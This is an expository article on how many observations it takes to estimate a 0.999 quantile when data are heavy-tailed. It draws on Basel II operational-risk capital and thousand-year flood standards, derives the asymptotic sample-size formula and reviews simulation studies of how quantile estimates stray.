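# How many observations it takes to estimate a one-in-a-thousand quantile, and why heavy-tailed data force extrapolation

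## Quantiles, heavy tails and the rule that raised the question

A quantile is the value that a varying quantity exceeds with a stated probability. Half of all values lie above the median, for example. The one-in-a-thousand quantile is the level that a yearly loss or a flood height exceeds with probability 0.001. It is also called the 0.999 quantile or the 99.9th percentile, because 99.9 percent of values fall below it. Bank supervisors and flood planners set standards at this level when they want to protect against events that most people will never see, but they usually have far fewer than a thousand observations from which to estimate it.

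An exceedance of a given value is an observation larger than that value, and the exceedance probability p is the chance that a single observation is one. The quantile q is the value whose exceedance probability is p. A sample of n observations contains, on average, np exceedances of q.

### Reading a quantile off sorted data

Suppose a bank has added up its losses from fraud and error for each of ten years. In millions of euros, smallest first, the totals are:

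1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.6, 4.7, 6.5, 11, 38

Statisticians call observations sorted by size the order statistics. An empirical quantile is an estimate taken directly from this sorted list, without a model of the distribution. One common rule multiplies n by 1 − p, drops any fraction, adds one and takes the value at that position, counting from the smallest. For p = 0.25 the product is 7.5, so the rule picks the eighth value, 6.5 million, and two of the ten years were worse than that. Statistical software offers at least nine variants, which differ in how they round or interpolate between neighbouring values. The choice hardly matters in the middle of a long list.

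The rule breaks down for p = 0.001. The product is 9.99, so the estimate is the tenth and largest value, 38 million. The estimate is also 38 million for p = 0.1 and for p = 0.000001, so the rule doesn't distinguish between events of very different rarity. For p = 0.001, the rule picks a value other than the largest only when there are more than 1,000 observations.

How far an empirical quantile can be from the true one depends on how closely the values around it are spaced. Five of the ten totals lie between 1 and 3 million, so an error of one rank in that range matters little. Going from the fourth value to the fifth adds half a million, while going from the ninth to the tenth adds 27 million. The density at the quantile, f(q), measures how concentrated the values are there. It is the probability per unit of value near q, or equivalently the slope at q of the distribution function, which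 gives the probability of a value no larger than x. Where the density is low, a small error in rank produces a large error in euros.

Any estimate also needs a margin of error. Another ten years of data from the same bank would give a different estimate, and the standard deviation of the estimate measures how much it would vary over many such repetitions. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) defines the relative error ε as two of these standard deviations divided by the true quantile, and ε has that meaning from here on. If ε = 0.1, about 95 percent of samples give an estimate within 10 percent of the true quantile, provided the estimates follow a bell curve, as they tend to when samples are large.

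### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, here always the upper one, and distributions differ in how fast their tails fall off. The normal distribution's tail shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). The exponential distribution's tail shrinks like e^(−x), so each additional unit of x divides the chance of exceeding x by about 2.7. A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm is normal, which tends to happen when many random factors multiply together. Its tail shrinks roughly like e^(−(ln x)²/(2σ²)), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The Pareto distribution's tail falls only as a power of x.

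A tail is heavy if it falls off more slowly than any exponential. Formally, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(μx), must grow without limit as x increases, for every positive μ. The lognormal and the Pareto have heavy tails, while the normal and the exponential do not. The last column below illustrates the difference.

| Distribution | One-in-100 value | One-in-1,000 value | Chance of exceeding twice the one-in-1,000 value |
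|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 2.33 | 3.09 | 1 in 3 billion |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 4.61 | 6.91 | 1 in 1 million |
| Lognormal (median 1, σ = 2) | 105 | 483 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Pareto (minimum 1, power 2) | 10 | 31.6 | 1 in 4,000 |

Someone who has protected against the one-in-a-thousand value can more or less ignore anything twice as large if the distribution is normal, but with this Pareto distribution, a quarter of the values that exceed it are more than twice as large. The lognormal in the table is slightly worse at this quantile, although any Pareto tail overtakes any lognormal tail far enough out.

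The power in the Pareto tail is the tail index, α. If m is the smallest possible value, the chance of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Take a smallest loss of €1 million and α = 2. Doubling the size of a loss then divides its chance by four, and a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. To find the one-in-a-thousand quantile, set the chance equal to p and solve, which gives q = m/p^(1/α), or €31.6 million. With α = 3 the same formula gives €10 million. With α = 1 it gives €1 billion, and at that point the average loss is infinite, though the quantile is still a perfectly ordinary number. (Shevchenko and Peters, like some others, write α for the level of the quantile, 0.999, so their formulas need a little translation.)

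The answer varies a hundredfold as the tail index varies between 1 and 3, and the analyst has to estimate that index from the same small sample.

### The Basel II requirement

Banking regulation made this a practical problem. *Basel II* (2004), the Basel Committee's international framework for the capital banks must hold against losses, introduced a category called operational risk. It covers losses from outside events or from failed internal processes, people and systems. Examples include fraud, botched transactions, lawsuits and fires. The category excludes bad strategy and damage to reputation. Most operational losses are small, but a few are very large. One rogue trader bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995, and unauthorised trades cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008.

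Banks could calculate the required capital in one of three ways. The simplest was to take 15 percent of average gross income over the previous three years, leaving out any year in which income was not positive. A more detailed version applied percentages between 12 and 18 to the income of each business line. Under the third option, which the Committee called the Advanced Measurement Approaches, a bank could build a model of its own losses and, with its supervisor's approval, hold the amount it calculated. Banks had reason to want this option because everyone expected the modelled figure to be lower, though some regulators limited how much lower it could go. Shevchenko and Peters put operational risk capital at major Australian banks in 2012 at about 1.8 to 2.5 billion Australian dollars, or 8 to 10 percent of their total capital.

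Banks that used a model had to meet a standard of accuracy. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), which restates the rules, requires a measure comparable to a one-year horizon and a "99.9th percentile confidence interval". In practice, this muddled phrase meant the 0.999 quantile of the bank's total operational loss over a year. The Committee declined to specify which distribution banks should use. It asked for at least five years of internal loss data, but accepted three from a bank that had just started using a model.

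Five years of data contain five yearly totals, and the chance that any of them exceeds the one-in-a-thousand level is about 0.5%.

A bank has many more individual losses than yearly totals, because it logs every event above some threshold, typically around €10,000. The usual method therefore models the number of losses in a year and the size of each loss separately, then combines the two into a distribution for the total. This helps, but the heavy tail is in the sizes. Shevchenko and Peters reproduce figures from a 2004 exercise in which US regulators collected losses from 23 banks. Outside fraud against retail banking made up 34 percent of the events and under 3 percent of the money lost, or about $38,000 an event. Another group, losses from client dealings and improper business practices that fell outside the standard business lines, made up 0.4 percent of the events and 67 percent of the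 money, or close to $80 million an event. A bank could log thousands of card frauds and learn almost nothing about losses in the second group.

The Committee acknowledged in its rules that estimates of the 99.9th percentile from loss data would be unreliable where the tail is heavy and the losses few, and it allowed banks to give expert scenarios more weight in such cases. Banks had to use scenarios and data from other institutions anyway. Roger Cole, a Federal Reserve official closely involved in drafting Basel II, told the trade press in *Key compromises made on op risk* that 99.9 percent had to be treated as "a soft standard" because no one had settled on the distribution. Mignola argued in *Uphill struggle* that measuring risk at that level was not possible. The final Basel III package has since replaced the bank-built models with a single standardised approach, as the EBA's *Policy Advice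 on the Basel III Reforms* records, but the same statistical problem arises wherever someone estimates a 0.999 quantile.

### Thousand-year floods

Flood planners regularly ask for a one-in-a-thousand quantile. The US Geological Survey's explainer *What is a 1,000-year flood?* defines the term as a flood of a size that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. In England the same probability has legal and financial consequences. The government's guide *Flood zones and what they mean* puts land in the low-risk zone if its yearly chance of flooding from rivers or the sea, ignoring any defences, is below 0.1 percent. Developers need a flood risk assessment to build on land with a higher chance of flooding.

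Hydrologists usually work with the highest flow of each year, so they get one observation a year from each river, and the records are short. According to the encyclopedia article *100-year flood*, as of 2014 fewer than 500 places in the United States had at least 90 years of such records, and only 11 had at least 120.

The "thousand years" in the name is a return period, which is 1 divided by the yearly exceedance probability. It is the long-run average gap between events, but people often misread it as a schedule. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* cites the Embarras River in Illinois, where the gaps between ten-year floods ranged from 4 to 28 years over 98 years of records. The same page gives a house on the edge of the hundred-year floodplain a 26 percent chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage, because the chance of no flood in that time is 0.99^30, or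 about 74 percent. USGS now prefers the term "annual exceedance probability" to avoid the confusion.

The same arithmetic applies to the thousand-year flood. If the years are independent and the chance stays at 0.001, half of all waits for the first such flood are shorter than 693 years, and one in ten is shorter than about 105. USGS runs more than 7,500 streamgages, so if the chance were exactly 0.001 at each one, the network would record an average of seven or eight thousand-year floods a year. Short waits and yearly counts like these are therefore consistent with correct estimates.

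The proviso that the chance stays constant matters, though, because new dams, paved-over land and shifts in climate all change how a river behaves. USGS warns that what used to be a hundred-year flood may not be one today. Even a thousand years of readings would therefore mix data from several different distributions. The calculations that follow assume independent observations from one unchanging distribution, which is the most favourable case.

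Even then, a thousand observations contain only one exceedance of the one-in-a-thousand quantile on average. There is a 37 percent chance that they contain none, a 37 percent chance that they contain exactly one, and a 26 percent chance that they contain two or more. The empirical quantile is the largest observation. For the Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a smallest loss of €1 million, the true quantile is €31.6 million. In 5 percent of samples of a thousand, the largest loss is below about €18 million, and in another 5 percent it is above €140 million. A bank that based its capital on one of the low samples would hold at most a little more than half of what it needed, and could not detect the shortfall from its data.

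How many observations, then, would be enough to bring the estimate within, say, 10 percent of the truth?

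## How the required number of observations is calculated

For losses that follow the lognormal distribution with μ = 0 and σ = 2 (the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm), the required number of observations is 140,986. Shevchenko and Peters give this figure to show that a bank can't estimate the 0.999 quantile directly from its own records. The derivation of the formula starts with an easier problem, in which the true quantile is known and we calculate how far chance could shift the share of observations above it.

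### From a share to a value

Each observation scores 1 if it exceeds q and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is p. A score of 1 differs from that average by 1 − p and occurs with probability p, while a score of 0 differs from it by p and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance is the average squared difference, so it equals p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

The variances of independent scores add up, so the total of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n gives the share of observations above q, and divides the variance by n². The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so for the share it is

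√(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error in an opinion poll comes from the same expression. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the expression equals about 0.001, so the typical error in the share is about as large as the share itself.

That is an error in probability, and a bank needs to know the error in euros. The statistician Udny Yule (1927) explained the conversion in a textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. Suppose a sample has slightly too many large values, so that a share p + δ of it lies above q. The empirical quantile is the cut-off with only a share p above it, so it must lie higher than q by some distance e, and a share δ of the observations must fall between the two. On a graph of the density, that share is the area of a strip e wide and about f(q) high. So e × f(q) = δ, or

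e = δ/f(q)

The strip has to be narrow enough to pass for what Yule calls "approximately a rectangle". If it is, the error in value is just the error in probability divided by a constant, and its standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p)/n) / f(q)

Setting two of these standard deviations equal to εq and solving for n gives

n = 4p(1 − p) / (ε² (q f(q))²)

The argument predates 1927, when Yule based it on the work of Edgeworth and Sheppard and cited Laplace for the special case of the median. Stigler (1969), in *Linear Functions of Order Statistics*, credits Smirnov with the first proof, in 1935, that the errors follow a bell curve in large samples. That proof covered one or two percentiles, and Mosteller extended it to several in 1946. Lecturers now usually derive the result in a line or two, as in McGill University's *Asymptotic Distribution of Sample Quantiles*. The central limit theorem gives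 a bell curve for the share of observations below the quantile. Rescaling that curve by 1/f(q), the slope of the function that turns probabilities into values, gives the bell curve for the quantile estimate.

### Why a thin density is expensive

Dividing by the density f(q) is the main reason the required number of observations is so large. The lognormal with σ = 2 has a density of about 0.2 at its median of 1, but only 0.0000035 at its 0.999 quantile of about 483.

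The average gap between neighbouring observations in a sample is roughly 1/(n f). In a sample of a thousand, neighbours are about 0.005 apart near the median and about 287 apart near the 0.999 quantile. An error of one rank therefore shifts the estimate by half a percent of its value near the median and by 59 percent near the 0.999 quantile. The error in the count is smaller in the tail, where p(1 − p) is close to zero, but the wider gaps far outweigh that.

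The same thing happens more mildly with light tails. Yule tabulated the standard error of several percentiles of a normal distribution as multiples of σ/√n. The multiple is 1.25 at the median and 1.71 at the ninth decile, the value that one observation in ten exceeds. The table stops there, but the formula gives 9.39 for the 0.999 quantile.

### The 140,986 example

The 0.999 quantile of a lognormal distribution is e^(μ + σz), where z = 3.09 is the 0.999 quantile of the standard normal. With μ = 0 and σ = 2, the exponent is 6.18 and the lognormal quantile is about 483.

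The density of the lognormal at that point is φ(z)/(σq), where φ is the standard normal density. Multiplying by q cancels the q underneath and leaves

q f(q) = φ(z)/σ = 0.00337/2 = 0.00168

The parameter μ has dropped out because it only sets the scale, like a choice between euros and thousands of euros, and a relative error doesn't depend on the scale.

For p = 0.001, the numerator 4p(1 − p) is 0.003996. For ε = 0.1, the denominator is 0.01 × 0.00168², or about 0.0000000283. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 140,986 observations when q f(q) is not rounded to 0.00168.

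The error in the estimate comes from random variation in the number of observations above q. A sample of 140,986 contains 141 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 12, and the remaining observations only establish how rare these are. Two standard deviations are nearly 17 percent of the count. Near q, a 1 percent increase in the value lowers the chance of exceeding it by about 1.7 percent, so a 17 percent error in the probability becomes a 10 percent error in the value.

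### How the number changes with ε and p

The required number of observations is inversely proportional to the square of the error. Halving the error from 10 percent to 5 percent quadruples the number to about 564,000, and an error of 1 percent requires 14.1 million. An error of 20 percent requires about 35,000.

The effect of p is less obvious, because q f(q) changes along with it. The formula gives these values for the same lognormal and a 10 percent error:

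| Exceedance probability p | Quantile q | Observations needed | Expected exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2,513 | 1,257 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 4,675 | 468 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 22,299 | 223 |
| 0.001 | 483 | 140,986 | 141 |
| 0.0001 | 1,699 | 1.02 million | 102 |

Even estimating the median takes 2,513 observations, because the distribution is so spread out. In the tail, making the event ten times rarer multiplies the requirement by six or seven. The factor is less than ten because the number of exceedances needed slowly falls for the lognormal. For a Pareto distribution, that number stays the same, so the factor is almost exactly ten.

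Banks often estimate a more extreme quantile than the regulator requires. *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (Opdyke, 2017) gives 0.9997 as a typical level for the capital that banks calculate for their own purposes, based on how often firms with an AA credit rating default. At that level, the lognormal example requires about 392,000 observations.

### Individual losses and yearly totals

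The Basel standard applies to a bank's total loss for the year. But a bank that records ten individual losses a year collects data ten times as fast as one that records only the total, so it might seem to need only a tenth as many years of data.

Shevchenko and Peters show that when the tail is heavy, an extreme yearly total nearly always comes from a single enormous loss. The chance that the total exceeds some very high level is then roughly the chance that one of the year's losses does, which is the average number of losses a year times the chance that any given loss exceeds that level. With ten losses a year, the 0.999 quantile of the total therefore corresponds to the 0.9999 quantile of a single loss. According to the last row of the table, the bank needs about a million losses to estimate that quantile, which would take 100,000 years to collect.

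Opdyke cites an earlier version of Shevchenko's calculation, which gave 50,000 to 100,000 years. Opdyke considers that range very conservative because this lognormal has a relatively light tail for operational losses.

Shevchenko and Peters say that even the largest external databases, which pool losses from many banks, are too small. That needs some qualification, since the US regulators' 2004 exercise alone gathered about 1.5 million losses. But in the years with reliable records, only about 18,400 losses a year were of $10,000 or more, and at that rate it would take more than fifty years to collect a million. The pool also mixed card fraud with lawsuits and large banks with small ones, so the losses were far from being draws from one distribution.

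Shevchenko and Peters conclude that banks have to extrapolate well beyond the data, and so must use parametric models, which are families of distributions specified by a few numbers that the analyst estimates. The calculation supports only part of this conclusion, because it shows that a 0.999 quantile cannot be estimated to within 10 percent by counting, but does not test whether a fitted curve can achieve that accuracy.

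A million observations are easy to get by simulation. A bank that has already chosen a model often estimates the model's 0.999 quantile by simulating years of losses, and the same formula applies to simulated years. Opdyke regards even ten thousand simulated years as inadequate, recommends many millions, and uses a billion as the benchmark for testing faster methods. More simulation makes the estimate of the model's quantile more precise, but it doesn't correct errors in the model.

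### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that observations are independent and come from one distribution. Operational losses are often not independent, because one faulty process or financial crisis can cause many of them. In an extreme case, where losses always came in groups of five identical amounts, the bank would need five times as many records for the same accuracy. Large losses are much more likely to cluster than to offset one another, so dependence usually increases the variance of the estimate. Opdyke writes that violations of the assumption "unambiguously would increase the variance", which is a little too strong, because observations that tend to offset one another would reduce it.

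The theorem, as stated in lecture notes from the University of Washington, also requires the density to be continuous and positive at the quantile. If 99.9 percent of a bank's losses are below €5 million and the rest are lawsuits that cost more than €50 million, the density between the two groups is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The empirical quantile jumps from one side of the gap to the other depending on whether the sample contains slightly too many or too few lawsuits, and collecting more data doesn't stop this.

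The last requirement is enough exceedances, and short records have far too few. For 1,000 observations from the lognormal, the formula gives a relative error of 1.187, or about 119 percent (Shevchenko and Peters print 1.18). They correctly conclude that the uncertainty is larger than the quantile, but 119 percent doesn't describe that uncertainty well. If the estimates were normally distributed, this error would put 95 percent of them between −91 and 1,057, and a lognormal quantity is never negative.

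In this case the exact distribution of the estimate is easy to find. The estimate is the largest of the thousand observations, which is below x only if all thousand are. If F is the distribution function, the probability of this is F(x)^1000. The middle 95 percent of samples give estimates between about 213 and 3,310. About 22 percent of samples give estimates above 1,057, whereas the bell-curve approximation gives only 2.5 percent.

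The approximation fails because the strip is no longer narrow. An error of 0.0001 in the probability moves the lognormal's quantile from 483 down to 456 or up to 514, which is nearly symmetric. An error of 0.001, which is typical with a thousand observations, moves it down to 316 or up without limit, since no finite value has an exceedance probability of zero. With a Pareto tail, even the formula's standard deviation can be wrong. For α = 2 and 1,000 observations, the formula gives a relative error of almost exactly 100 percent, but the true standard deviation of the largest observation is infinite.

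Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, suggest having at least 30 observations beyond the quantile, which for p = 0.001 means 30,000 observations in total. A simulation they reproduce suggests that this may be too few. It drew 10,000 samples of 200 values each from the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are as heavy as those of a Pareto with α = 1. It then compared the actual spread of three sample quantiles with two approximations, the bell curve and a skewed distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest observations. The skewed distribution was much closer to the actual spread with 5 or 40 values beyond the quantile. The bell curve did about as well only with 60, which for p = 0.001 would mean 60,000 observations.

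The formula is more accurate for light-tailed data. In *Sampling errors of quantile estimations from finite samples of data*, Roy, Laprise and Gachon (2016) generated 15,000 samples of every size from 10 to 8,000, from a normal distribution and from a family that includes the exponential. They expressed the standard error of the estimated quantiles as a multiple of σ/√n, as Yule had. Using only samples of 3,000 or more, which on average contain three to eight values above the 0.999 quantile, they found a multiple of 7.82 for the normal and 27.24 for the exponential. The formula gives 9.39 and 31.6, which are too high by about a fifth and a sixth respectively. That is tolerable for planning, although even a correct standard error wouldn't make the estimation errors follow a bell curve.

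Roy and colleagues also found that the standard error of the 0.999 quantile follows the 1/√n pattern only from about 550 observations upwards, probably because the estimate from a smaller sample is just the largest value. Even 550 observations are not enough for a reliable estimate. By their multiples, the relative error is still about 22 percent for the normal distribution and 34 percent for the exponential, and neither has a heavy tail.

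The normal approximation is reasonable for the 140,986 figure, because a sample of that size has 141 expected exceedances. For an error of 50 percent, the formula gives 5,639 observations, with between five and six expected exceedances, which is too few for the approximation to work well. The formula is therefore least reliable when someone uses it to calculate an error bar for a small sample. Exact intervals based on the order statistics avoid the approximation, but they can't make up for a lack of data.

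The formula is also hard to apply to real data because it contains f(q), the density at the quantile, which is unknown while q is still being estimated. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst advise against plugging in an estimate, because densities are hard to estimate even with plenty of data. The far tail contains very few observations. Shevchenko and Peters avoided this problem by assuming a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, but the required number of observations depends heavily on that choice. With σ = 3, the same calculation gives about 317,000.

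## How heavy tails multiply the number

The number of observations needed rises from 141,000 to 317,000 when σ goes from 2 to 3 because the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly as the value rises.

### The local tail index

Suppose someone raises the cut-off from q to 1.01q. The strip between the two is 0.01q wide and about f(q) high, so the tail loses a probability of 0.01 × q f(q). As a percentage of the original p, this loss is

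a = q f(q)/p

The number a is the local tail index. If a = 2, raising a threshold by 1 percent makes an observation about 2 percent less likely to exceed it.

For a Pareto distribution, *a* equals the tail index α at every point. Other distributions have an *a* that changes along the tail. For an exponential distribution, *a* equals the quantile divided by the mean, so it grows without limit. For the lognormal with σ = 2, *a* rises slowly, from 1.33 at the one-in-100 quantile to 1.68 at one-in-1,000 and 1.98 at one-in-10,000.

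Putting ap in place of q f(q) turns the formula for the required number of observations into

n = 4(1 − p) / (ε² p a²)

Without the a², this expression gives the sample size for an easier problem, estimating the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold. A bank with €50 million in reserve, for example, can estimate the probability of a larger loss by counting the losses above €50 million, so the density doesn't matter. If the true probability is 0.001, estimating it within 10 percent takes 399,600 observations for any distribution. A sample of that size contains about 400 exceedances on average, with a standard deviation of about 20, so two standard deviations are about 10 percent of the average.

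Dividing a small percentage error in the probability by a gives the corresponding percentage error in the value. A 10 percent error in the value therefore corresponds to an error of about 10a percent in the probability, and the required number of observations is 399,600 divided by a². The table gives the results for p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1.

| Distribution | Local tail index a | Observations needed | Expected exceedances |
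|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0) | 10.4 | 3,700 | 3.7 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 8,400 | 8.4 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 3.4 | 35,000 | 35 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2 | 99,900 | 100 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 1.7 | 141,000 | 141 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1 | 399,600 | 400 |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 million | 1,600 |

Estimating the quantile takes 48 times as many observations for a Pareto distribution with α = 1 as for an exponential distribution. At α = 1, the quantile is as hard to estimate as the probability. When α is smaller, the quantile is harder to estimate. With α = 0.5, for example, a 5 percent error in the probability shifts the quantile by 10 percent.

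The first two rows rest on about four and eight exceedances, too few to trust a formula that assumes the estimates follow a bell curve. Under the exact distribution of the order statistics, with 3,700 observations from the normal, the middle 95 percent of estimates run from about 9 percent below the true quantile to 11 percent above it, so the formula happens to be about right. But the estimate is then the fourth-largest observation, and a rounding rule that picked the third-largest would raise it by about 3 percent.

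The normal row also depends on the mean being zero, because relative error depends on where zero is. Suppose men's heights are normal with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. The one-in-a-thousand height is then about 197 cm, a is about 95, and the formula gives a sample size of 45. A sample of 45 men will rarely include anyone taller than 197 cm, so the formula doesn't apply. But the tallest of the 45 will almost certainly be within 10 percent of 197 cm, whereas the largest of 45 operational losses is unlikely to be that close to the one-in-a-thousand loss.

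### How far estimates stray in practice

Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, studied the same problem for banks' trading losses, where the usual target is the 99 percent quantile of a day's loss. They show that for a power-law tail with k expected exceedances, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true quantile is approximately

1/(α√k)

Doubling this gives the relative error ε, so the result agrees with the formula above when p is small. The paper states it for α above 2, but the proof needs that condition only for a different measure, the average loss beyond the quantile.

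They also consider a bank with 1,000 days of data, and so ten expected exceedances. An estimate at the bottom of the 95 percent range has a true exceedance probability of about 1.62 percent instead of 1 percent, whatever the value of α. But the shortfall in money is larger when the tail is heavier. By the same approximation, the estimate is 12 percent too low if α = 5 and 25 percent too low if α = 2.5.

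These are large-sample results, so Danielsson and Zhou tested them by simulation. They drew 20 million samples of each size from Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. For each sample they divided the empirical 99 percent quantile by the true one. The table shows the range that contained 99 percent of these ratios.

| Observations | Expected exceedances | Range for α = 2.5 | Range for α = 5 |
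|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.72 to 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.74 to 1.51 | 0.82 to 1.29 |
| 12,500 | 125 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.94 to 1.07 |

With 300 observations and α = 2.5, a bank's estimate of the 0.99 quantile could fall anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the true value. Even the fifty years of trading days in the last row leave an error of about 10 percent either way. Accuracy depends mainly on the number of exceedances, and a sample has a tenth as many above the 0.999 quantile as above the 0.99 quantile. Estimating the 0.999 quantile to within the same three ranges would therefore take roughly 3,000, 10,000 and 125,000 observations.

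The simulated errors are larger than the formula predicts. With α = 5 and 1,000 observations, 1/(α√k) gives a standard deviation of 6 percent of the true quantile, but the simulation gave 9 percent. Most of the gap arises because Student's t follows its power law only far out in the tail. At the 99 percent quantile its local tail index is about 3.7, and using that in place of α raises the predicted standard deviation to 8.6 percent. Using the eventual tail index in the formula therefore understates the error.

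The ranges also extend much further above the true value than below it because, as with the lognormal earlier, equal errors in probability produce unequal errors in value. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2.5, an estimate of the value exceeded 1 percent of the time is 19 percent too low if its true exceedance probability is 1.7 percent, but 62 percent too high if that probability is 0.3 percent. Both probabilities are off by 0.7 percentage points.

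The standard error does not show this skew. For 300 observations and α = 2.5 it was 0.33. A bell curve with that spread would put 99 percent of the ratios between 0.15 and 1.85, and both limits are too low. The skew also raises the average estimate, which was 11 percent above the truth with 300 observations and 3 percent above it with 1,000.

Danielsson and Zhou found similar uncertainty in the daily returns of US stocks from 1926 to 2014. The true quantile of real data is unknown, so they used the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original data with replacement and measures how much the estimate varies among them. They drew blocks of consecutive days to keep some of the clustering of volatile days. When the estimate is scaled to 1, the average 99 percent range was 0.65 to 1.49 for 300 days of data, 0.74 to 1.35 for 1,000 and 0.84 to 1.20 for 5,000.

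The upper ends of these ranges are probably too low. The stocks had an average tail index of 3.31, and in simulations with indices of 3 and 4, the ranges for 300 observations reached 2.16 and 1.85, well above 1.49. A bootstrap sample can't contain a loss larger than the largest one in the original data, so the bootstrap misses the samples that would have produced the highest estimates. With 5,000 days, the standard error was 0.07, compared with the roughly 0.04 that the formula gives for independent observations with an index of 3.31. Clustering of volatile days is a likely reason for the difference.

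Danielsson and Zhou conclude that the large-sample theory becomes accurate only with about half a century of daily data. Observing the same number of exceedances of the 0.999 quantile would take five centuries.

### From single losses to a yearly total

The weight of the tail also determines whether an extreme yearly total is likely to come from many slightly high values or one enormous one. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman imagines polling 50 students about their heights and Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet and the followers to 1,025,000. The likely explanation is that many students are slightly over six feet tall and one has about a million followers. Wierman calls the first pattern a conspiracy and the second a catastrophe.

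An example with two losses explains the difference. Suppose the losses are independent, each follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of €1 million, and they total €100 million. By density, a split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50. For two independent standard normal quantities that total 8, the even split is about 9 million times as likely as 8 and 0. With exponential distributions, the joint density depends only on the total, so every split is equally likely and the exponential is the boundary between the two patterns.

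Probabilists call the heavy-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump. In its usual form, it states that for n independent losses and a very high level t,

P(total > t) ≈ n × P(one loss > t)

The right-hand side is also approximately the chance that the largest of the n losses exceeds t. A distribution is called subexponential if the approximation becomes exact as t grows, as it does for the lognormal and the Pareto. The single-loss approximation divides p by the average number of losses a year and takes the corresponding quantile of a single loss. Shevchenko and Peters used it to get their figure of a million losses.

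*Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) computes precise 0.999 quantiles of the yearly total for several cases in which the number of losses varies randomly around its average. The table compares the single-loss approximation with these values.

| Distribution of one loss | Average losses a year | Single-loss approximation | Precise quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 10 | 1,699 | 1,779 |
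| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 100 | 5,063 | 5,853 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 1,000 | 13,451 | 21,149 |
| Pareto shifted to start at 0, α = 1 | 10 | 9,999 | 10,081 |
| Pareto shifted to start at 0, α = 1 | 1,000 | 999,999 | 1,012,800 |

At ten losses a year the approximation is 4.5 percent too low for the lognormal and under 1 percent too low for the Pareto. It gets much worse for the lognormal as the number of losses grows, because it leaves out every loss except the largest. A thousand of these lognormal losses total about 7,400 in an average year. With a lighter tail the approximation can fail completely. For a hundred lognormal losses with σ = 1, it puts the one-in-a-thousand year at 71, less than half the average year's total.

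Hernández, Tejero and colleagues approximate a quantile of the total loss in *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (2012) by starting with the quantile of the largest loss and adding corrections for the others. The first correction is the expected total of the other losses, given that none exceeds the largest. For ten lognormal losses with σ = 2, it adds about 71 and brings the approximation within 1 percent of the precise value. Because the correction uses only losses below a fixed level, it also works when the average loss is infinite, as with the Pareto with α = 1.

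The principle holds only under certain conditions. *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) notes that the approximation requires the number of losses in a year to have a light tail, since otherwise a bad year could simply be one with an enormous number of losses. The result also changes when the size of a single loss is limited. *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (2022) finds that when heavy-tailed quantities are cut off at some maximum, a very large total comes from the smallest number of big terms that can produce it. If no lawsuit can cost a bank more than €100 million, a year with €250 million in losses must include at least three large ones.

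### Why recording every loss doesn't save time

Recording every loss gives the bank data faster, but a proportionally smaller share of losses exceeds the single-loss quantile it needs, so the two effects cancel.

Suppose the bank has λ losses a year and T years of records, or λT losses in all. The single-loss quantile has an exceedance probability of p/λ, so the expected number of exceedances is

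λT × p/λ = Tp

The result does not depend on λ, so after T years the bank has about as many useful exceedances as it would if it had recorded only yearly totals. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2, an error of 10 percent still requires 100 exceedances, which means 100,000 years of data, or a million losses at ten a year.

The lognormal with σ = 2 gave nearly the same result earlier because its local tail index at the one-in-10,000 value is also close to 2. A bank that fits a curve to the tail can also use its smaller losses, so it may need far fewer years of data if the curve has the right shape.

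### Totals with light tails

When the tail is light, individual loss records help a lot. Suppose a bank has exactly ten losses a year, each drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of €1 million. Losses total €10 million in an average year and €22.7 million in a one-in-a-thousand year. The single-loss approximation puts the one-in-a-thousand total at €9.2 million, which is below the average. The ten losses in a one-in-a-thousand year average about €2.3 million each, and about a tenth of all losses are larger than that. Within a few decades, the bank will have seen plenty of losses of the relevant size.

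Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, tested how much this matters. They treated each sample of individual values as if it were the whole distribution and used it to estimate the probability that a sum of independent draws would exceed a high level. In one experiment, the sum had ten terms and the true probability was about 1 in 100,000. They repeated each estimate 100 times with fresh data.

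For three light-tailed distributions, including the exponential and the normal, samples of 1,000 values gave estimates scattered around the true value. With 100,000 values, the middle half of the estimates were within 50 percent of it. For Pareto distributions with α of 2.5, 5 and 10, the estimates were still far too low with 100,000 values. With a million, they were about as good as the light-tailed estimates from 1,000.

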